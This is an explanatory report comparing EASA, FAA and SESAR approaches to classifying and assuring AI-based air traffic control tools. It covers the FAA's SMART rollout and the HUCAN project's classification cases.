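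Applicants also leave out tasks that a human does alone and tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning. As a result, the AI level can fail to reflect how automated the whole system is. Suppose a learned detector passes the conflicts it finds to a hand-written resolver, which sends climb instructions by itself. On a literal reading, the AI level is 1A because the learned part only analyses information, although the combined system acts on its own. The provider's safety assessment would still cover the combined system.

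If several levels apply, the highest one counts, and an applicant in doubt assumes the higher level. EASA says that an AI level, unlike a level of automation, does not change during operation. A tool that offers advice when the sector is quiet and sends instructions itself when the sector is busy would therefore be at least 2A. Its maker would take on all the duties of that level even if the tool acted by itself for only ten minutes in a shift.

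### What a higher level adds

Issue 02 contains about 130 objectives, each stating something the applicant should do. EASA sorts them by AI level into four groups: those for every tool from 1A to 2B, those that start at 1B, those that start at 2A, and those for 2B alone. A tool at a higher level therefore has all the duties of the levels below it and may have more.

Whatever the AI level of the tool, every applicant has to carry out in full what EASA calls the trustworthiness analysis, which covers the description of the tool, the safety and security assessments, and ethics. Even the maker of a 1A conflict detector has to consider data protection, unfair bias, environmental impact and loss of skill among controllers. One of the ethics objectives is that the tool "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". No useful detector could meet this objective if it were read literally, since reliable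 alerts tend to make controllers scan less. An applicant would presumably argue that the risk is small and that training keeps it small.

Learning assurance involves mostly the same steps as ED-324, from requirements on the data to tests of the installed model. The assurance level matters more for these objectives than the AI level because they concern the model and its data. A network that misjudges a climb is equally wrong whether it advises the controller or sends the instruction itself.

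Explainability is a tool's ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how it reached its result, with suitable detail and timing. EASA distinguishes between engineers, authorities and accident investigators, who need to examine the model's inner workings and can take weeks to do so, and controllers, who need enough information to judge whether an output makes sense while there is still time to choose another action. For the ranked remedies, this might be a short note that the first option keeps seven miles between the aircraft and the second keeps six but delays neither. A controller with eight minutes left could ask for more detail, but with ninety seconds left that detail would be a distraction. The objectives require applicants to decide in advance when an explanation appears. A level 1A tool makes no recommendation, but a controller may still want to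 know why it flagged a pair of aircraft.

Other explainability objectives deal with the tool's limits. The tool should indicate how confident it is and monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions for which the maker guarantees its performance. If a new aircraft type climbs faster than anything in the training data, the tool should detect this, and the controller's training should cover what to do next.

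Unlike the other objectives, those on human–AI teaming require abilities as well as evidence. The tool must be able to build its own representation of the situation, share it with the user, suggest a better plan, justify its suggestion, accept a rejection, and agree to a new division of tasks. One objective requires the tool to detect poor decisions by the user when time is short, alert the user and help. Under EASA's definitions, shared awareness and renegotiated tasks belong to Level 2B. Another 14 objectives apply only to tools that use speech or gestures, so the maker of a mouse-driven conflict tool can ignore them.

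This makes some systems at the upper end of Level 2 hard to classify. A resolver that sends climb instructions on its own authority but cannot discuss them has too much authority for 2A and lacks the abilities that define 2B. Under the rule on doubtful cases it would count as 2B, and its maker would then have to add a dialogue function or show why the collaboration objectives do not apply.

### Combining the level with the assurance level

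The second rating adjusts how strictly each objective applies. For the most critical tools, the applicant must satisfy many objectives "with independence", which in assurance work means that someone other than the developer checks the result. For the least critical tools, EASA leaves some objectives to the applicant's discretion.

Whether EASA will consider a tool at all also depends on its assurance level. EASA reasons that experience is limited and that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet. For supervised learning, it will therefore initially accept only ground tools whose learned components need AL4 or a less demanding level. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data carry no correct answers, the limit is AL5. The rule is stricter for ground tools than for airborne ones, for which EASA excludes only levels A and B. It allows level C, which it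 treats as equivalent to AL3. The AL4 limit is also one level stricter than the draft of ED-324, which extends to AL3.

The conflict resolver shows how the two ratings interact. If the manufacturer trained it on controllers' recorded choices, it falls under supervised learning. The advisory version ranks three remedies, which makes it 1B. In its safety assessment, the provider relies on the controller to read each remedy before speaking, and arrives at AL4. EASA would consider the tool. Its maker would have to define the sectors and traffic it can handle, keep the training, validation and test data separate, test the installed model as well as the trained one, and design explanations that a controller can use. The maker would also set thresholds for monitoring the tool in service, perhaps including one for the share of remedies that controllers reject, since a rise could mean that the traffic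 has changed.

Now the manufacturer adds a button that sends the chosen remedy by data link. The AI level rises to 2A because the tool carries out the action. The controller still reads the remedy before pressing the button, so the assurance level may well stay at AL4. Most of the new duties concern the interaction between controller and tool, such as ensuring that the controller can see what the tool has sent and stop it.

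A third version, which could use the same model as the other two, picks the remedy and sends it while the controller watches. This makes the tool Level 2A or 2B, depending on how much the controller can check. A bad choice reaches the aircraft unless the controller notices in time, so the tool may be assessed at AL3, in which case EASA would currently reject the application.

The table adds two tools that are high in either authority or criticality and low in the other. The assurance levels are assumptions, since only a safety assessment of a real control centre could establish them.

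| Tool | AI level | Assurance level | Position under Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict detector, no advice | 1A | AL3 | Not accepted for now |
| Resolver, controller radios the remedy | 1B | AL4 | Accepted |
| Resolver, controller sends the remedy by button | 2A | AL4 | Accepted, with more duties on interaction |
| Resolver that sends remedies by itself | 2A or 2B | AL3 | Not accepted for now |
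| Tool that automatically sends revised arrival times to the airport | 2A | AL5 | Accepted |

The detector has the least authority in the table, yet it is one of the two tools that EASA would not accept. EASA expected such cases. It calls the AI level "rather independent" of criticality and gives a safety-critical 1A application as its example. Full authority lets a controller overrule a bad remedy, but it is of little help when the detector fails to raise an alert. The tool that sends arrival times acts without anyone's approval, but the worst it is likely to do is leave a gate crew waiting.

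EASA rules out any reduction in assurance level for the items in a learned constituent, although conventional practice sometimes gives credit for a backup. The detector's manufacturer therefore could not lower their level by adding the geometric formula. Changing the concept of operations looks more promising. If the centre keeps its conventional detector in full use and adds the learned one for earlier warnings, a miss by the network would not reduce today's protection, and the assessment might result in AL4. The authority would have to judge whether controllers would keep using the old detector once the new one had proved better.

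### What Issue 02 leaves out

Issue 02 defines Level 3 but contains no objectives for it. EASA considers that Levels 1 and 2 leave accountability unchanged, because a person still oversees the operation. Giving the system full authority would require reconsidering who is accountable for its decisions. EASA also wrote that the existing ATM regulations "open the path" to Levels 1 and 2, but it listed several pieces of supporting material that might need changes, including those on software assurance, monitoring after a change, and training for the engineers who maintain the equipment.

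Issue 02 also excludes reinforcement learning and any model that keeps learning after approval. The exclusion of reinforcement learning affects conflict resolvers in particular. A resolver trained on controllers' past choices would fall within the guidance, but one trained in a simulator with rewards would not, even if both had the same display, AI level and assurance level. Large language models were part of the roadmap's long-term scope, but Issue 02 has no guidance specific to them.

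This guidance is not binding. EASA describes the objectives as usable but neither definitive nor detailed, and adds that meeting them does not guarantee approval.

### From guidance to rules

EASA is turning the guidance into rules in two steps, under task RMT.0742. The first step covers what is common to all of aviation. On 10 November 2025, the agency published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with new detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety while helping innovation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it sets general standards for tools that support their users or cooperate with them, which corresponds to Levels 1 and 2. The proposal covers ethics and human factors as well as assurance. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) says it concerns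 data-driven systems.

The consultation was due to last three months, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan found the proposal still listed as awaiting EASA's responses.

The second step matters more for air traffic control because it would connect the general specifications to the rules of each domain. The task's terms of reference list the regulations it may amend, including Regulation 2017/373 on service providers, the two 2023 regulations on ground equipment and its makers, and Regulation 2015/340 on controllers' licences. EASA had planned this second proposal for 2026, but it had not appeared by September. EASA slides on ICAO's website give 2024 to 2027 as the dates for the whole consolidation phase. A provider that wants to introduce a learned resolver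 in January 2027 will therefore have to work with the concept paper, the general equipment specifications and its own safety assessment.

On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3, which includes operations where the human is remote or absent. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper under the current roadmap.

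EASA also has a new Level 0, which it defines in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific as AI that automates the acquisition and analysis of information without direct interaction with an end user and without a link to decision-making (EASA, 2026). In the same paper, EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI cooperation or collaboration" instead of "human-AI teaming", the term used in Issue 02. A learned filter that removes false radar echoes before the tracking software runs might qualify for Level 0, because controllers don't interact with it. But if it removed a real aircraft's echo, the effect could be worse than that of a bad recommendation. Whether the filter has "no link to decision-making" is also debatable, because every decision in the control room depends on the radar picture.

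mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the opening chapters of the proposed issue, describes other changes. For Level 3, a person could exercise remote oversight and step in only when alerted. Alternatively, an independent technical system could take over the watching, an arrangement that EASA calls delegated oversight. The blogger also describes a "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that a tool makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions and never below a set floor.

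That would relax the ban on reductions in Issue 02. If EASA applied the change to ground tools and kept the present ceiling, the learned detector could drop from AL3 to AL4 and become acceptable. The idea has some appeal, since banning a detector that catches more conflicts than the current one also reduces safety. But the case for a benefit would rest on estimates of conflicts that controllers prevented, which are among the weakest evidence a manufacturer has. A manufacturer could therefore be asking for lighter assurance based on estimates that fuller assurance would have checked.

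### How the EU AI Act reaches air traffic tools

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems, including rules on data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to air traffic tools indirectly, through Article 108, which amends Regulation 2018/1139, the basic aviation safety law that sets EASA's tasks. When the Act was still a proposal, EASA expected the equivalent article to ensure that future rules on airworthiness, ATM and unmanned aircraft took account of the high-risk requirements.

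A requirement of the Act therefore passes through several stages before it affects the maker of a conflict tool. The Commission must take the requirement into account when amending regulations such as 2017/373 or 2023/1768, and EASA writes the specifications that give it technical content. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to Section 2, intended first for the domains identified in Article 108 and later for the rest of aviation. EASA stresses that authorities must apply the Act consistently with existing aviation rules and certification processes, which suggests that it wants to avoid a parallel approval.

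Most of the Act's provisions on high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU. The Council gave its final approval to a set of simplifying amendments in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which new rules apply. An air traffic tool's duties under Section 2, however, begin when the aviation regulations incorporate them, rather than on these general dates. That timing depends on EASA's second proposal and on how long the Commission takes to adopt the result.

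### The case for proportionality, and the objections

EASA wants proportionality to be central to the framework, and argues in its September paper that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It applies this to AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work, such as software that helps to analyse data. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also has a practical motive, which AIN reported as the hope of encouraging "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". A provider is unlikely to try out a learned forecast of sector workload if it requires the same paperwork as a conflict resolver.

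However, the AI level reflects what the user is entitled to do, rather than how much the user relies on the tool. A controller with full authority over a 1A detector may still depend on it completely. EASA seems aware of this gap, since the same paper warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The classification assumes that the user can do what the concept of operations describes, so under the current framework that question has to be answered through the safety assessment and the human factors objectives.

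Accountability is also a problem at level 2B, where EASA describes the user's authority as partial but holds the user accountable for the operation. A controller could reasonably ask how to answer for a climb instruction that a tool issued within its own share of the authority. EASA would reply that the controller can intervene in every action at that level, but this is a good answer only if the controller has time to intervene.

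Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* describes industry concern that compliance could slow development or affect competition, and that adapting to the framework may take significant investment. Proportionality only partly addresses these concerns, because the trustworthiness analysis alone accounts for 21 of the objectives in Issue 02 and applies in full to every tool. A small company with a 1A tool at AL5 would still have to assess ethics, security, environmental impact and the loss of skills, and it would have fewer sales to spread the cost over than the maker of a large control system.

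## The FAA's approach to AI in air traffic control

In the EU, a manufacturer designs a conflict tool, a service provider buys it, and EASA and a national authority oversee them. In the US, the FAA both makes the safety rules for aviation and runs air traffic control. When the FAA buys a system, its Air Traffic Organization follows its own safety risk management process. The guidance for that process uses DO-278A for software assurance, according to the FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a March briefing to the agency's research advisory committee.

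This arrangement should make it easier to rate a tool's level of automation. A European manufacturer struggles to rate its tool alone because the rating depends on the provider's procedures, but the FAA controls both the procedures and the purchase. The drawback is that the agency that wants a new tool's benefits also judges whether it is ready.

### Learned and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, mainly covers aircraft equipment. It mentions air traffic management as an area where AI may improve safety, but excludes the use of AI to make airspace more efficient. Its most useful idea for ground tools is the distinction between learned and learning AI.

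The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Engineers assess learned AI before use and monitor it afterwards. They may retrain it on operational data, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. Nobody can assess every version of a learning AI, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA suggests that this may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. In 2024 it thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It gave learning systems a lower priority and expected them to remain an early research topic for more than three years.

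The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI helps identify when the evidence about a model will go out of date, which a level of automation can't do. If a resolver retrains itself every night, that evidence goes out of date even though the level of automation stays the same. A frozen resolver that sends instructions by itself only in busy periods changes level during a shift, but it is still learned AI, and the evidence about its model remains valid.

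The boundary is less clear when a manufacturer retrains a model offline every night and runs automated tests before the morning shift. Each version is fixed while in use, so the tool appears to count as learned AI if the tests amount to proper assurance. The FAA recognises that the need for assurance limits how often a manufacturer can update a model, and wants methods for revisions that are "sufficient and proportional". It has not said how much testing this would require.

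The controller's role does not depend on whether the model is fixed. A resolver with a frozen model is learned AI whether it advises the controller or sends its own instructions. The FAA leaves the difference between advising and sending instructions to the assurance level and to human factors work. Its principle is to treat problems between people and automation as human factors issues, unless AI introduces risks that other automation might not have. This is reasonable for complacency, which controllers can develop with any reliable alarm.

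Retraining may create a risk that concerns both fields. Suppose controllers learn over a year that their detector is late to flag fast-climbing departures, so they watch those aircraft more closely. A new version flags departures well but misses more descending aircraft. Its overall miss rate is the same, it is still learned AI, and its level of automation hasn't changed, but controllers are still focusing on departures. The FAA's exception for risks specific to AI could cover this case, though the roadmap offers no method for dealing with it.

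The FAA also differs from EASA on responsibility. It wants people to treat AI as an algorithm or computer and never as a human, partly because human-like language obscures who is responsible. The FAA says responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer when automation takes over a person's task. EASA holds the user accountable for the operation even at Level 2B, where the user has only partial authority.

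The two agencies also disagree about dialogue between AI tools and their users. EASA expects a 2B tool to justify its proposals and renegotiate tasks. The FAA wants pilots to understand that a system containing AI is not a human "with whom they can reason or negotiate". If the FAA took the same view for controllers, a manufacturer might have to build a dialogue function for Europe that the FAA would discourage in the United States.

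The FAA is exploring an approach to evidence called Overarching Properties, which requires an argument for intent, correctness and innocuity. For the conflict detector, intent means that its requirements describe what controllers need, and correctness means that it meets those requirements. Innocuity means that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A test can show that the detector flags a known conflict, but it is much harder to rule out unexpected behaviour in traffic that nobody thought to test.

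The roadmap also raises the question of why a simpler, conventional backup should not be the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. For the detector, nuisance alerts from the geometric formula are one reason, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the formula catches the dangerous cases that the network misses.

### The 2024 plan for certifying ground tools

Air traffic tools were part of a separate effort. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to plan research on certifying new technologies for the national airspace. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* concluded that existing software assurance did not consider how machine learning learns from data. The 2024 briefing set out a certification framework and listed three technical gaps:

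- **Learning.** Conventional assurance has no requirements or reviews for training data, test data or the learning process.
- **Requirements.** Engineers may be unable to trace requirements to data, or parts of an algorithm to its outputs. Low-level requirements are especially difficult.
- **Results.** Testing every range of inputs and outputs may be impractical, and repeatable tests may only be possible for locked models. Current practice also does not support probabilistic outputs.

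The joint EUROCAE and SAE group is trying to solve largely the same difficulties. The FAA also identified a regulatory gap that matters to an agency that buys software. The criteria for off-the-shelf and reused AI may have to differ from those for conventional products. For example, a detector trained on traffic around Chicago could perform worse in Denver even if the code were identical.

Under the framework, the FAA would first ask whether AI suits the problem. One condition is that wrong predictions do little harm, which would seem to exclude a detector that controllers rely on to keep aircraft apart. The agency would then estimate the necessary rigour from the AI's risk and function, and would set the assurance level separately through a safety assessment.

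The risk estimate covers components such as data quality, the method of learning and human involvement in decisions. Assessors score the elements of each component from 1 to 10 and average the scores, which could hide a serious weakness. If three elements score 2, 2 and 9, the component scores only 4.3, even though the element that scored 9 may matter most.

For the function, the FAA lists seven types. The examples in the table are illustrations.

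| Function | What the tool provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Near real-time information for a user who makes the final decision | A forecast of sector workload |
| Situational awareness | Information for a user to evaluate | A combined picture of weather and traffic |
| Strategic decision-making | Notice of expected values for detecting an event or condition | A warning that demand will exceed capacity this afternoon |
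| Tactical decision-making | Notice of an imminent or probable event | A warning that two aircraft will conflict in eight minutes |
| Perceptive detection | An alert when something happens | An alarm for an aircraft on the wrong runway |
| Human-to-system interaction | A recommended action to reach the best outcome | Three ranked remedies for a conflict |
| Multi-system interaction | The best course of action, using data from several systems | A set of reroutes around a storm |

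This list is closer to a scale of automation than the learned and learning distinction is, but it describes what a tool produces, with little about who acts on the output. A resolver that sends the climb instruction itself has no obvious place in the table. The human involvement score in the risk estimate might reflect whether a controller or the tool acts, provided the other scores did not dilute it.

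Under its framework, the FAA would treat a retrained model as previously certified software that needs a new approval, and would assess what had changed. It would also consider keeping certification test data separate from the data used for training and ordinary testing. The first version of the framework covered only uses with a low safety impact, so a conflict resolver would probably need a later version.

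### Automation categories for aircraft

In September 2025 the FAA published its own automation categories in the *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation*. The categories apply to individual tasks because the agency considers a phrase like "autonomous aircraft" too broad for setting requirements. The framework distinguishes the categories with three yes-or-no questions.

| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
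|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

The category significantly affects how reliable the system must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. With supervised automation, the pilot must be able to recognise undesired behaviour and correct it or take over. Alternative automation needs no supervision while it operates, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot has to do the task when it doesn't. Autonomous automation has to handle every possible condition because nobody can step in.

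The framework covers all kinds of aircraft, including drones, and their pilots and operators. It has no categories for controllers or ground systems, so it applies to the conflict detector only by analogy, though the analogy is useful. If the task is to detect conflicts and the controller must keep scanning, the detector is supervised. If the centre's procedures let the controller stop scanning, it becomes alternative automation, which would need to be more reliable. EASA would rate it 1A in both cases because it only analyses information.

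If the task is instead defined as separating aircraft, the detector would be assistive, however much the controller depends on it, because it can't separate aircraft itself. To capture that dependence, an assessor would have to define the task narrowly. The FAA allows for this, noting that applicants may need to break a high-level task into smaller ones, but someone still has to decide how small those tasks should be.

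The categories also describe what the pilot is supposed to do, which may differ from what the pilot does. A supervised system, for example, stays in its category even if the pilot has stopped paying attention. The FAA warns that pilots may rely too heavily on automation and lose skills, and it acknowledges that traditional failure analysis does not cover the range of pilot behaviour.

### SMART

The FAA began using an AI planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) on 21 September 2026. SMART predicts congestion and recommends changes to schedules and routes, using about 200 data streams that include weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Air Space Intelligence, a software company, supplies it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes SMART as an enhancement within another product under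 the contract, Flow Management Data and Services, which will become the core system of the agency's national command centre.

SMART's role appears to have shifted during development. In April 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that a controller would get a notice to change an aircraft's path up to two hours before a conflict, The Air Current reported. In the version now in use, the recommendations go to managers. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Local managers there decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

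EASA would probably rate SMART as 1B, because it helps people choose a course of action and they keep full authority. The rating under the FAA's 2024 list is less obvious. SMART could be advisory, since people evaluate its output before deciding, or could count as multi-system interaction, since it combines many sources to find the best routes.

Neither rating describes the controllers' position, because managers have authority over the recommendation. If a reroute brings more aircraft into a sector than SMART predicted, the controller has to handle them without having chosen the plan. In a 9 October letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen lawmakers asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after local managers accept it, and how the FAA records such overrides.

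SMART also falls outside the scope of the FAA's two main public documents on AI. The roadmap excludes the efficient use of airspace, which is SMART's main purpose, and the 2025 framework covers aircraft. That leaves the agency's acquisition process. A European provider buying a similar tool would not need an EASA certificate either, since flow management equipment requires only a statement of compliance. But the provider would have to notify a separate authority of the change, and that authority could review the provider's safety argument.

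The published material on SMART says very little about assurance. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet, describes the tool as a planning layer alongside existing systems and does not mention testing. It also does not identify the models or specify whether they were built with machine learning or continue to learn in use. Its statement that SMART "continuously updates forecasts" does not show that the models keep learning, because a frozen model can also update forecasts when given new data.

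The lawmakers asked for the missing evidence and wanted the FAA to pause the tool until the agency answered. They asked whether the FAA had made an In-Service Decision, its formal authorisation for operational use, whether officials had signed a Safety Risk Management Document, and how accurate the models were in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked about a White House memorandum that classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. According to the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, that classification requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough training for operators. These requirements depend on where an agency uses the AI, so a tool that only advises could still be high-impact.

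The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days in the Washington area before wider deployment. The agency extended it to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, 50 days after the launch. By then SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes, or fewer than four a day. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) gives FAA figures for the average savings per reroute, which were 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. The figures cover the benefits for rerouted flights, but not how many recommendations managers rejected, how often the forecasts were wrong, or how workload changed in the sectors that received the extra traffic.

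Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated the system before expanding it. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that they asked for the validation data and details of the safeguards against an outage by 30 November. The lawmakers also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment.

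Their letter mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a contributor, noting that the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That separation limits the effects of a software fault, but a poor recommendation could still reach controllers through the managers who accept it. The FAA has not published an assessment of that risk.

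## The HUCAN project: four tools classified on two scales

The European ATM Master Plan, which SESAR revised in 2025, has its own scale of automation levels and sets the level that air traffic management should reach by 2035 and by 2045. A developer therefore has to work out two levels for a tool, one to show where it fits in the plan and one to find out which of EASA's objectives apply. HUCAN, the SESAR project on certifying advanced automation, applied both scales to four cases and found some functions hard to classify.

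### The Master Plan levels

The Master Plan scale describes the work that remains for the human. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, an appendix to the plan, defines four roles. The enhanced decision-maker (level 1) makes all decisions from an overview of the feasible options. The director (level 2) receives one optimal solution, improves it where necessary and makes the final decision. The supervisor (level 3) decides which aircraft the automation will guide and can override it. The safeguarder (level 4) oversees a system that works by itself until it risks leaving the conditions it was designed for.

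Level 0 is below these roles, and SESAR's 2024 proposal for the scale also had a level 5 with no human supervision. Contissa and colleagues describe how the proposal matched each level to one of EASA's. The table applies the proposal to the two airliners on crossing tracks.

| Master Plan level | Human's role | What happens to the conflict | EASA AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | Makes and carries out all decisions | The tool flags it | 1A |
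| 1, decision support | Enhanced decision-maker | The tool shows every heading and altitude that would resolve it | 1B |
| 2, resolution support | Director | The tool proposes a climb of 1,000 feet, which the controller accepts or improves | 2A |
| 3, conditional automation | Supervisor | The controller has assigned both aircraft to the tool, which resolves it | 2B |
| 4, confined automation | Safeguarder | The tool separates all the traffic and asks for help if a storm takes it outside its limits | 3A |
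| 5, full autonomy | None | The tool separates all the traffic in all conditions | 3B |

The Master Plan levels correspond to EASA's only where AI provides the automation. SESAR expects simple tasks to reach high levels of automation without AI, so a hand-written program that keeps aircraft separated in light night traffic could be at Master Plan level 4 and have no EASA AI level.

Even for learned tools, the levels match only roughly. The tool that proposes a climb is at Master Plan level 2, which the table pairs with EASA's 2A. But under EASA's guidance it would be 1B if the controller still gives the instruction by radio, because the tool only recommends the climb, while a 2A tool acts automatically. The pairing is correct if the tool also sends the instruction once the controller approves it, but the definition of a director doesn't require that.

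Level 3 has a similar problem. EASA expects a 2B tool to share its picture of the traffic with the controller and renegotiate who does what. A tool that only takes the aircraft the controller clicks on fits the definition of level 3 without having either ability.

How well level 4 matches EASA's scale depends on how closely the safeguarder watches the system. The roadmap describes a system that works autonomously "under the supervision of the human", which could mean constant monitoring with the right to override anything. In the 2024 proposal, as Contissa and colleagues describe it, humans supervised the system only on request or when it was outside its domain. This limited supervision is much closer to EASA's 3A, where the user can override the system only when safety requires it.

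Contissa and colleagues also note that perception and analysis count as fully automated at every level of SESAR's scale. The levels differ only in who decides, who acts and how much authority the human keeps. Two of LOAT's four columns therefore have no effect on the SESAR level. A centre where controllers find most conflicts by eye and one that relies on a learned detector would both be at level 0, even though a software error could do far more harm in the second.

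### Targets for 2030, 2035 and 2045

SESAR expects European air traffic management to be at level 0 in 2030, with machine learning gradually entering flow management, air traffic control and airport landside operations. The target for 2035 is level 2. By 2045, SESAR wants level 4 in certain phases of flight, with lower levels in situations outside the scope set for it. Machines would then exchange most routine messages directly, and voice would no longer be the main means of communication.

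The tools SESAR lists for 2035 include automatic speech recognition, attention guidance and better trajectory prediction for detecting and resolving conflicts early. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) adds that conflict tools will by then use trajectory data sent by the aircraft. This could weaken the case for a learned conflict detector, because the aircraft's computer has much of the information about a climb that the ground system lacks.

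These targets set a single level for all of Europe. Some arrival managers already propose a landing order that the controller can change, which resembles the work of a director at level 2, yet the European target for 2030 is level 0. The plan evidently rates the operation as a whole, so a provider can't tell from the 2035 target which of its tools must reach level 2.

SESAR also lowered one of its intermediate goals. In a draft of the plan, it called for significant progress by 2030 on control centre platforms designed for level 4. In the final text, this became level 2 and above, although the target for 2045 is still level 4. But SESAR became more open to AI in the short term. In the draft, it expected only marginal use by 2030 and did not include air traffic control among the uses.

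The plan lists the risk that EASA's rules will not support enough early adopters, which would cause Europe to miss the 2035 milestone. SESAR aims to address this by aligning EASA's safety plan and the supporting standards with its own timetable. The outlook for level 2 is reasonable because EASA's present guidance covers both 1B and 2A, at least for tools that need AL4 or a less demanding assurance level. Level 4 is harder because it corresponds to 3A, for which EASA had no objectives until it proposed Issue 03 in June 2026.

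### HUCAN's four cases

HUCAN ran from September 2023 to February 2026 with just under €1 million of EU funding. Its partners included Deep Blue, the law department of the European University Institute, and the German, Dutch and Italian aerospace research centres. According to *Holistic Unified Certification Approach for Novel systems based on advanced automation*, the project's page in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, the team first analysed the levels of automation and certification issues of four cases, and later used the same cases to validate its certification method and design guidelines. Any mistake in the classification could therefore have affected the later work.

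In their 2024 summary, Lanzi and colleagues describe the cases only as new concepts and systems for the dynamic use of airspace and capacity on demand, and report no level for any case. Judging by the references in HUCAN's publications, the cases were probably dynamic airspace configuration, an arrival-scheduling assistant, the ENSURE project and Maastricht's ARGOS.

Dynamic airspace configuration changes the shape of sectors to suit the traffic. If a sector will be overloaded at four in the afternoon, a manager might split it in two or move a boundary. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SolPJ.09 W2 44 V3 Contextual Note* lists software support for this, including detecting overloaded spots, monitoring the measures taken, and "what-if" and "what-else" functions. A what-if function calculates the effects of a possible change the manager enters. A what-else function looks for alternatives the manager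 may not have considered.

ENSURE deals with airspace that crewed aircraft and drones use at different times. *R&D case*, by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, describes ENSURE's aim as automating data exchange between air traffic management and U-space, the European system for managing drone traffic. One set of trials concerned military drones monitoring sites in the North Sea, close to the approach routes into Amsterdam. When a drone mission needs a block of controlled airspace, an airspace manager reviews the request and accepts or rejects it. If it is accepted, the approach controllers have to keep their traffic out of the block, so they need to know in good time when it will close.

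ARGOS is an automation programme at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. It is the most ambitious of the four because its software is meant to take over routine control work. The controller would work alongside the software in some conditions and supervise it in others.

The levels in the table are illustrative and are not HUCAN's ratings. The EASA levels apply only to tools with a learned component, so each tool is assumed to have one.

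| Tool | EASA AI level | Master Plan level | Where assessors could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic airspace configuration | 1B | 1 | Is a what-if calculation analysis or decision support? |
| Arrival scheduler | 1B or 2A | 2 | Does a list of predicted landing times amount to a proposed order? |
| ENSURE's airspace tool | 1B | 1 | Is the user the airspace manager or the approach controller? |
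| ARGOS | 2A to 3A | 2 to 4 | Does a tool with several modes have one level? |

ENSURE's rating of 1B describes the position of the manager, who sees a request and its likely effects and has full authority to refuse it. But for the approach controller, the closure is a decision someone else has already made. The controllers who receive traffic rerouted by SMART are in much the same position. EASA's procedure begins with a list of users, but the level itself cannot show that a tool advises one person and constrains another.

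### Where a prediction becomes advice

Lanzi and colleagues report ambiguities in classifying automated systems, "particularly concerning decision support and detection/prediction functions", and conclude that the framework has gaps. They do not say which of the four cases caused the ambiguities. Judging by the definitions, they could arise because the same calculation can count as a prediction or as advice, depending on how the tool displays it.

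Suppose an arrival tool predicts that three aircraft will reach the runway at 14:10:00, 14:10:40 and 14:13:00. If it shows each time next to the aircraft's symbol on the radar screen, it only analyses information and would be 1A on EASA's scale and level 0 on SESAR's. If it lists the aircraft by time instead, the list is also a first-come, first-served landing order. A controller could reasonably treat that order as a recommendation, which would make the tool 1B and perhaps level 2, even though the model, its training data and its errors are the same.

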